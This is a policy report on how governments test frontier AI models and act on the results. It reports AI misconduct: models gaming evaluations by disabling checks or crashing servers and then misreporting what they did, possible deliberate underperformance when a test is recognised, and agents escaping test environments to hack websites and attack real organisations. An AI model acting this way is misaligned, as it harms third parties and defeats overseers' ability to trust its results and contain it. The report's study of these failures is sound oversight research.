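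The network's third exercise, announced in July 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both parts. In the cyber part, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australian testers ran two unnamed open models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench (40 tasks) and InterCode (79 tasks). They gave the models ten attempts at each task and changed one setting at a time.

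The choice of puzzles affected scores more than any setting did. In one set of runs, the stronger model succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on InterCode and about 11% on Cybench. Changing the instructions or removing one of the model's tools had no significant effect, and making the output more random lowered the score of only one of the two models. A regulator that specified every setting but let the developer choose the puzzles would therefore leave the developer in control of what affected the score most.

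Chance also had a large effect on the results. On InterCode, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 tasks, and the other did so on 39. A laboratory that tried each task once could get a noticeably different set of successes if it repeated the test. Five attempts per task removed most of the uncertainty, and ten removed little more.

Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail. In another task, both models failed all ten times, and the testers traced this to a file that the test computer could not download, though an ordinary web browser could.

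In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the testers often had difficulty deciding what counted as a failure. For example, they had to agree on whether an agent does anything wrong when it sends someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. They used two language models as graders and had people check the results. A follow-up by the Singaporean and Korean institutes looked at how agents handle sensitive data in routine tasks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) notes that human and automated graders may reach different verdicts because they interpret a task and its context differently.

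The exercises provide little evidence that governments can check one another's results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found only three published exercises. The institutes that led each one also ran the models. The first used easy benchmarks that the institutes themselves considered largely outgrown. In the third, the laboratories agreed on a baseline and divided up the variations, so they did not independently repeat one another's full tests. The United States took no part in the third, though the testers used an American version of Cybench.

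Adan and colleagues also distinguish between designing a test and running it. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks and translated material into Kiswahili, but they found no record that it ran a model. The EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed. Its staff could therefore operate an agent evaluation by mid-2025, which is useful for checking a developer's work, but this doesn't show that they could have built one.

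### How the result depends on effort

Models read and write text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on a task. In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported the effects of raising this cap. Models solved about 8% of the institute's short hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. No model could complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million.

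The technical study behind the briefing also covers other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger budgets than testers normally allow, and let them submit more than one answer. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether an answer was right and five without.

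| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
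| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because the starting budgets were already generous. UK AISI put the improvement on those two benchmarks at about 25% when it measured from 1 million tokens instead. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget, which is small. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

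Feedback explains some of the pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25 points when testers told it whether each answer was right, and by 9 when they did not. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, since an attacker knows when a break-in has worked. A patient asking a chatbot about chest pain has no similar way to tell whether an answer is right, so regulators should not assume that more computing raises every risk equally.

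The third joint exercise seems to contradict these results, probably because its two models were older and weaker. Doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely helped the stronger model on Cybench, and both models' gains had mostly levelled off before 1 million. In March 2026 UK AISI and its partner Irregular reported that, since November 2025, recent models had been able to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger on cyber tasks. A cap that the network's experiment had justified in mid-2025 was too low for the best models less than a year later.

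The token cap also affects how fast progress appears. UK AISI tracks a cyber time horizon, which is like METR's but covers hacking tasks and requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%. For models released in the year before the briefing, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A government that planned its staffing around the low-budget trend would need better tests sooner than it expected.

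### A verdict that changes with the budget

According to the briefing, one recent model had a cyber horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of two hours or more (an invented limit), two laboratories could test this model without making a mistake and still disagree about whether it needed them. The laboratory using the smaller budget would find the model at a third of the limit, and the one using the larger budget would find it at twice the limit.

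Assuming that the horizon grows as a constant power of the budget between the two measurements gives a rough estimate of the budget at which the verdict changes. The horizon grew 6-fold while the budget grew 20-fold, so the power is log 6 / log 20, or about 0.6. Tripling the horizon from 40 minutes to two hours would then take 3^(1/0.6), or about 6, times the budget.

| Legal limit on the horizon | Model stays under the limit below about | 
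|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 million tokens |
| 2 hours | 16 million tokens |
| 3 hours | 31 million tokens |

For any limit between 40 minutes and four hours, the developer could determine whether its model passed by choosing the computing budget for the test. The law or a standard would have to set the budget along with the limit, and somebody would have to raise the budget as models become able to use more. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra computing no longer lets a model complete harder tasks.

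UK AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would complete four out of five hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The estimate holds only for the institute's own setup, a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks similar to those in its set, which suggests that a legal threshold based on such an estimate would need to specify similar conditions. By comparison, the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations is easy to apply because a company can count the operations, but it does not measure whether a model can hack anything.

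### Scores won by cheating

Cheating makes models look stronger than they are, whereas low budgets make them look weaker. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman on the research blog of CAISSI (then called CAISI), defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the testers built it. Some models found the answer online. Others satisfied the automatic scoring without doing the work, for instance by disabling the checks their code was supposed to pass.

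The centre built a tool to search its past test records for such cases. On Cybench, models succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of all runs. The share was highest, at 4.8%, on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit a particular security flaw. Some models instead overloaded the server until it crashed. These figures are lower bounds because the tool can miss cases.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model in its study tried to cheat. The study covered five models with 475 runs each, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of its 475 runs (14.1%), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This rate is not comparable with the American figures, because UK AISI counted attempts and the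 American centre counted successes.

More capable models did not try to cheat more often, and UK AISI concluded that the way a company trains a model has a substantial influence on cheating. The institute uses the word without implying that a model means to deceive anyone. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably report what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In one case, the testers had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert.

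UK AISI's staff read the records of every evaluation it publishes, and to their knowledge cheating has not inflated any published result. But reading the records takes time, and sometimes cheating has already spoiled an evaluation by the time it is found. According to UK AISI, cheating significantly harmed METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Regulators should therefore count a success only after somebody has checked how the model achieved it.

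### Tests that a model can recognise

A test of behaviour also depends on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes simulations that tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The testers also asked the models to tell records of tests from records of real use, and all the models did about as well as guessing.

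That is reassuring for this test, which the institute built to resemble its staff's real use of a coding assistant, but it is not conclusive even there. Models sometimes remarked without prompting that they seemed to be in a test, and the study lists this awareness as a complication for its results. A preview of Claude Opus 4.5 made such remarks somewhat less often than Sonnet 4.5, but it may have recognised tests without saying so.

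Other test environments are easier to recognise as tests. In April 2026 UK AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw into a closed test environment. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite measures to prevent this. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its good result is evidence only of how it behaves in tests. This is less of a problem for capability tests, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. If the model fails, however, the failure could be deliberate.

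### Tests that models outgrow

Within a few months, The Last Ones, a cyber range that divides an attack on a company network into 32 steps, went from a hard test to one that the best models could finish. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which did much better but got stuck on a second range, Cooling Tower, built around industrial equipment. McFadyen and colleagues note that a newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to solve both ranges from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon solved one of them. UK AISI had already concluded that ranges without defences would no longer separate the strongest models. Its harder replacement, Zero Energy, separated them in November, but two models solved it immediately.

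A test that has become too easy for the newest models can still support a legal decision. If a law imposed duties on any model able to complete an attack like The Last Ones, the range would have clearly shown in spring 2026 whether a model met that threshold, and would continue to do so. It could not show how far a newer model exceeded the threshold, so a law with several levels of duty would need a harder range for each higher level. Developers may also train on material close to a public test, which is a reason to keep some tasks secret.

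### What money and staff could fix

Many of the problems in these experiments have known solutions that cost money. Running each task five times would remove much of the effect of luck, and raising the token budget is simple but expensive. UK AISI's study ran 71 short hacking tasks five times each, which could take up to 17.8 billion tokens per model at 50 million tokens per run, compared with 0.9 billion at the lower cap. Costs will grow as tasks get longer, because the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time a task takes a person. An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that would take someone an hour, and billions on a week's work.

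People could repair faulty tasks, read test records and build new test ranges. The American centre now runs its coding tests offline and, for cyber tests, allows only software downloads and approved websites. It also rewrote unclear instructions, including a rule that had forbidden models to look up any further information about a security flaw. That rule would have stopped them from reading the target's source code, which human researchers routinely do. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the centre had allowed internet access on a well-known coding benchmark and learned only from other testers' records that they had run it without access. A short agreed document could have prevented the mismatch.

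Safe facilities also require money and staff. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. The agents had internet access so that the test would mirror a real attacker's tools. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most of the work only around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Several of its teams worked on the repairs with help from the NCSC. A small national authority could not easily spare that many people. It could keep its tests offline instead, which would make them safer but less like a real attack.

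The US government is expanding its test programmes in much the same direction. In a March 2026 overview, NIST said its AI testing centre, then still called CAISI, was testing models for general ability and for cyber, chemical and biological risks, running quick evaluations of Chinese models, and testing how well agents resist attack. MeriTalk reported that the centre also asked industry how it measures the security of agents. In July the centre published a joint assessment with UK AISI, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. These programmes add tests and testers, but outsiders could learn less from them once the centre stopped publishing its research.

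### What needs new science

The most important gap is between test results and harm in the world. Suppose a model breaks into 12 of 12 simulated networks. The number of extra break-ins next year also depends on how many criminals can get the model, what they could already do without it, and how quickly companies fix their systems. Researchers do not yet have an accepted formula that combines these factors, so regulators could not calculate the increase even with more money.

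Researchers could start to test how well evaluations measure risk by comparing models' scores before release with the incidents that follow, but they still lack a reliable count of incidents. Uplift trials are a more direct test. Researchers randomly give some volunteers access to a model and the others only ordinary tools, then compare how far each group gets on a safe stand-in for a dangerous task. NIST's draft guide would make such trials more consistent. But no ethical trial can include the real attack, so researchers must still use judgement to estimate actual harm from results on the stand-in.

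Other open questions are more tractable. UK AISI wants to know whether low-budget runs can predict how a model would perform with a large budget, which would cut costs sharply, and whether the link between human time and tokens holds outside cyber and software work. More researchers would probably bring answers sooner, though nobody could say when. NIST's cryptographers faced similar uncertainty while waiting for outsiders to find weaknesses in the new encryption schemes. It is less clear how tractable the problem of detecting cheating and test awareness is. People can catch much of it today, but UK AISI warns that its current methods may work less well as models improve.

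### Acting on imperfect tests

Regulators in other fields have acted without perfect tests, making weak ones useful through the rules around them. Breath tests only approximate how badly someone will drive, and the FDA approves drugs after trials that miss some dangerous side effects. The steamboat inspectors of 1852 used a water-pressure test whose basic idea came from the Franklin Institute's early boiler research, though they knew that boilers also failed from heat and low water.

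One such rule is a safety margin. The inspectors tested a boiler at 1.5 times the pressure at which they let it run. An AI regulator that had the budget for only 2.5 million tokens per task could likewise set its limit well below the level it considered dangerous. On UK AISI's figures, the margin would have to be far larger than 1.5 times, since the larger budget raised one recent model's horizon 6-fold and the horizon at the frontier about 7-fold, from 2 hours to 14. The regulator would also have to keep revising the margin, because newer models gain more from extra computing. A margin that large would make the rule cover many models that pose little danger.

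Another approach is to check results in the field. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the laboratory emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. The EU kept its laboratory test and, from 2017, added measurements on the road. For AI, the equivalent would be to monitor models in ordinary use. That may become less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

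Boiler inspectors could correct their tests by studying explosions, and the FDA can correct its tests using reports of side effects. But regulators will have little evidence of this kind about the AI harms that governments fear most until the first one happens. Nuclear regulators face the same problem and handle it partly by calculating how components might fail together, but they understand those components much better than anyone understands a language model.

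A regulator can still use today's tests if it treats successes and failures differently. Once cheating has been ruled out, a successful attack on a realistic range is good evidence that the model can carry out such an attack, and a government could require safeguards on that basis now. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have spent too little or chosen the wrong tasks, or the model may have held back. Poor evaluation science is therefore a serious obstacle to a law that requires a regulator to certify models as safe. It is a smaller obstacle to a law that imposes duties once a model has shown a dangerous ability. That kind of law mostly lacks an agreed threshold and the legal power to act on it.

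## Cases in which political will and capacity came apart

A government can act on a dangerous test result only if someone has run the test and someone has the legal power to respond. In 2026 the United States, Britain and the EU each had part of what this requires.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | The Commerce Department can use export controls on a model; CAISSI has no powers of its own | UK AISI has none over developers | The AI Office can demand documents and access to models, require changes and impose fines |
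| Skilled staff | A few dozen at CAISSI | About 250 at UK AISI, over 100 of them technical | About 40 in the AI Office's safety unit |
| Standards | A voluntary testing framework, still unpublished in September, and classified cyber benchmarks ordered in June | UK AISI's own tests, with no legal threshold | A voluntary code of practice and no harmonised standard |
| Action in 2026 | Restricted two Anthropic models; delayed, then approved, an OpenAI model | Tested models, published results and warned organisations | Sent formal requests to more than 30 companies; reportedly plans to investigate two |

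These events took place between April and December 2026, so nobody knows yet how most of them will end. Several of the American and European accounts come from anonymous sources.

### The American decision on Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing the national-security risks of AI, but their statements and actions changed remarkably after the announcement. Evidence of what a model can do seems to have increased political will, although that evidence came first from the model's developer rather than a government test.

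On 12 June Anthropic announced that it was cutting access to two powerful models, Mythos and Fable, to comply with an American national-security order. The Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers, so it needed neither an AI statute nor an evaluation. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, objected that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

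CAISI, the department's testing centre, seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's abilities, but that its evaluations seem to have had little influence. In this account, the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, the Commerce Secretary. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, but Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access. The centre was also only marginally involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

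This account calls for some caution. Transformer relies on Politico for the list of officials, describes CAISSI's part with words such as "reportedly" and "seems", and cites two anonymous sources on the centre's current role. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for work on AI safety. But nobody involved appears to have claimed publicly that the tests decided the matter.

More capacity would probably not have changed the decision. UK AISI had tested a preview version of Mythos in April, two months before the order, so the White House did not lack information about what such a model could do. Ten more testers at CAISI would have improved the briefing, but the same people would still have argued over it. A law requiring the Commerce Department to base its decision on CAISI's findings might have changed the outcome, or at least made it easier to predict.

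The White House was willing to restrict a leading American company's best models, but not to let its own testing agency decide when to do so. Political will, as defined here, includes letting a regulator use its powers, so the United States had too little of it even though its government took the most drastic action of the three.

### Fewer reports and less independence

CAISI's position had been weakening for months. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of the company was part of the reason for his removal. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its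 assessments of models.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, questioned that halt in a letter and described its background (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. He told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would choose when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

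There is a reasonable case for this, since a detailed public report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers pick a model or copy a method, and the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than a standards institute does. Budd accepted much of this argument and called the NSA's expertise world-class. But he asked the administration to let CAISSI keep working alongside the other agencies and to publish its research as far as possible. He pointed out that CAISSI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in models they might otherwise have used.

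National security is a better reason for withholding some results than for a general halt. A finding that a foreign model is easy to hijack, for example, mainly helps people who might install it. The administration seems to have made at least one exception, since the centre and UK AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

Fall resigned that month. A Commerce official told Axios, in *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, that his appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks, but there was still none in early November. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously, for a story on ABC News, that by then the administration had asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that officials might soften or withhold findings to please the technology industry.

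Others think that working more closely with the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience partly supports this. UK AISI is part of a ministry and has no legal independence, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer reports that the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. But UK AISI still publishes its results, so outsiders can notice when ministers ignore them. Outsiders have no such check on the American arrangement, and by November the centre still had no permanent director and had not resumed regular publication.

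The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News. Publishing a finished document takes almost no staff, so this shortage of standards is a choice. That month Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the Associated Press reported in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

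If Abiri's argument about deregulation is right, an agency that gets better at finding problems will gain no powers and may lose some. CAISSI lost its freedom to publish and some of its independence as its subject became more important. But the government also blocked two American models and set up a classified testing process, so it is not simply deregulating. In October the White House put a new Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Control over AI seems to have moved from a standards institute to security officials and the president's staff. A theory about who controls an agency explains this better than a theory about hostility to rules.

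The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress, would write CAISSI's duties into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. Two anonymous sources told Transformer that legislators wanted to authorise more, closer to the $100 million in a broader draft bill, but a procedural rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Bullock told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". Putting the centre's duties into law would make it harder for a president to sideline, but would not oblige anyone to follow its advice.

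### What Britain gets from voluntary access

UK AISI tests models because developers let it, and this voluntary arrangement has worked better than sceptics might expect. Transformer notes that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which describe the models' abilities and risks, each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a company chooses what to publish and some American findings may be secret. Still, the institute found flaws in the world's most advanced models and told the developers about them, and its findings reached the public. It also reports unflattering behaviour by models. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) mentions a UK AISI report in which an Anthropic model took on "multiple fake identities".

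The arrangement depends on companies volunteering bad news as well as access. In May, OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board. The public learned of this only on 4 September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. UK AISI had no right to demand the records of that incident, and it has no right to demand a fix or a delay when its own tests find problems.

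Britain's access to models also depends on the US government. Most of the developers that UK AISI tests are American, and after the Mythos order a British official could reasonably wonder whether a similar order might stop the institute from testing the next model. An agreement between the institute and a developer would offer little protection.

British ministers have known about the gap in the law since at least July 2024. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, they promised to seek requirements for developers of the most powerful models. In October 2026 they were still only considering stronger protections and a way to report serious incidents.

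Whether capacity is Britain's binding constraint depends on the goal. A bigger institute would find more flaws and tell developers about them, and it would need no statute to do so. Legal powers, rather than more testers, would help the government stop a company from releasing a model or learn what happened after an accident. Ministers have funded testing generously but put off deciding on legal powers. This is easier politically, since testing a company's model annoys the company much less than forbidding the model's sale.

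### The EU's first use of its powers

The EU is the only one of the three with a law written for general-purpose models and an office to enforce it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require corrective measures since 2 August 2026. In serious cases it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a company can face a fine solely for ignoring a request for information.

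The office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, but it soon went further. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in America, Europe and Asia. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Virkkunen's speeches about the first requests. On 9 October she told the office's Scientific Panel that they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In Dublin five days later she said that they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

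That question had become urgent over the summer. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July, and Anthropic said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office, unlike UK AISI, can send formal requests, and Constantin writes that it did so after judging the documents insufficient. She cites a Euronews report that she had not verified independently.

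*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December, based on anonymous sources, that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Ireland's data protection authority took 31 months from the start of the GDPR to fine its first large technology company, so the AI Office has not been slow by European standards.

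### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as the first test of whether the AI Act covers models that escape. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers argue that they fall outside the AI Office's authority. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental break-in.

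The Commission can argue that Article 2 does not exclude everything before a release. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would cover little if Article 2 excluded all pre-release work. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that officials are considering such a case. The alleged breach would then be the company's failure to foresee the escape, and the test itself could be lawful.

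The Commission's case would be stronger if the company had already deployed the model internally for its staff, because the Commission's guidance treats that as placing a model with systemic risk on the market. The case would be weaker if the model was an experimental version that nobody had used outside the test. The companies' replies may establish how the model had been used before any court has to decide the legal question.

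For these two incidents, the binding constraint is probably the law's reach. The office has acted on the Act's general wording without any standard, so the lack of a standard for the duty on cyberattacks does not stop it from opening a case, although that lack first looked like the main obstacle and more capacity seemed likely to help. More inspectors would get through the replies faster but would not narrow the exemption.

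Standards could still matter later, because a company facing a large fine can argue that nobody had told it what adequate containment meant, and a court might have some sympathy.

The incidents are also unusually well suited to investigation by a small office. To show that a company contained its model badly, investigators need its logs, internal messages and risk assessments, all of which they can demand, but they do not need to measure what the model can do. A dispute over a released model's abilities would be harder, because the company could challenge the office's tests, and the EU has few tests of its own. The European Commission plans a new European evaluation capacity that covers cybersecurity, but does not expect it to be operational until 2027.

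The Commission's motives are harder to establish than its powers. According to the *New York Times* interviews, its leaders were undecided about stricter regulation. Opening the investigations would be evidence of political will. If the Commission drops them and cites the exemption, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the decision was legal or political.

### Three American bills

In the United States, pressure for a law grew quickly after the summer. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By early December there were three more ambitious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models, and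 would let states keep stricter laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do | What it would have to build first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | A supply of credible outside testers and staff to review their work |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval, which every advanced model would need before release | The same, plus enough reviewers to avoid a queue |
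| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases, limit the pace of development | A corps of public evaluators, written standards and a way to measure pace |

The last column is an inference from each bill's design.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill that scaled its requirements to the size of the developer and would have replaced a patchwork of state rules with national ones (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In November Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a version that sets a federal minimum instead. It also covers catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the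 original, is not on the new bill. Trahan's version has no binding standards, so the regulator would have to justify every decision to block a model from scratch, probably in court.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make a shortage of regulatory staff immediately visible, because developers could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. If approvals were slow, developers would probably push for more reviewers or later deadlines, as makers of drugs and medical devices did.

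Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, as Maloy is a Republican. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

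Its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, so it would cover much of what the EU's exemption may leave out. If each of about five leading developers had six resident evaluators (an invented number), the government would need about 30 people for that task alone, roughly CAISSI's entire staff on the lower estimate.

The draft would also let CAISSI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Both can be measured to some extent. METR's estimate of how fast task length is growing is more reliable than its estimate for any single model, and inputs such as computing operations can be counted. But a limit for one company would rest on the few models it has built, which give a much less certain growth rate than the whole industry's record.

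Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, most likely because the evaluators and standards do not yet exist. The EU's first call for AI specialists took at least nine months, and UK AISI and its partner spent five months building a single cyber range. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, which fits this explanation because using it requires little more than a signature. Capacity is unlikely to be the only reason, since companies would also need time to prepare and a long delay may make the bill easier to pass.

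During an 18-month wait, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about sixfold at METR's original doubling time of seven months, or about 23-fold at the more recent doubling time of four months. Standards written in the first months would need revision before they took effect.

Eighteen months may also be too short. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about an earlier proposal for a testing requirement, which it expected to bind developers only as far as the centre could keep up with new releases. It also said that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. This argument favours the SAFE AI Act's design over the other two, provided Congress funds the evaluators during the 18 months rather than afterwards.

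None of the bills can become law soon. Any that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, and would then need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If the SAFE AI Act passed as drafted, the Commerce Secretary could order a halt from the start, but would have few government evaluators to consult for the first year and a half, much as when the decision on Mythos was made.

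## Trials of substitutes for scarce public capacity

A government that lacks standards or evaluators can sometimes rely on companies, nonprofits or software to do part of a regulator's work, often within months. Each substitute eases one shortage, but someone with expertise still has to check it.

### A code of practice in place of a standard

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the longest record. The AI Act required a code by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties for these models began. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the work and write the drafts. The process opened on 30 September 2024, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part and commented on three drafts. The experts published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. On 1 August, a day before the duties began, the Commission and the member states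 confirmed that the code was adequate.

The code took just over nine months, compared with 41 months for Europe's first AI standard. The chairs had to listen to objections but did not need the participants' consent, and no national bodies voted on the text.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

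Under the Act, providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only the standard gives a presumption of conformity. The AI Office could therefore find that a company that followed the code had still broken the law, without first rebutting that presumption. Signing still has practical benefits. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and that other companies may get more requests for information.

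The code leaves each company to set the missing thresholds. Its safety chapter tells companies to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Each company decides what level of risk is acceptable and must justify its choice. The code also asks companies to bring in qualified outside evaluators. The drafters evidently expected these to be scarce, because a company that searches and finds none may go ahead without them if it allows for the extra uncertainty.

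The code achieved its first purpose, letting the duties start on time. It is unknown whether the code will help the AI Office win a case, since the office has not yet fined anyone.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It points out that the failures behind the Hugging Face hack arose much earlier in development, and that testing the finished model could not have caught them. An evaluator who works inside the company can examine training, the company's own use of its models and its safeguards.

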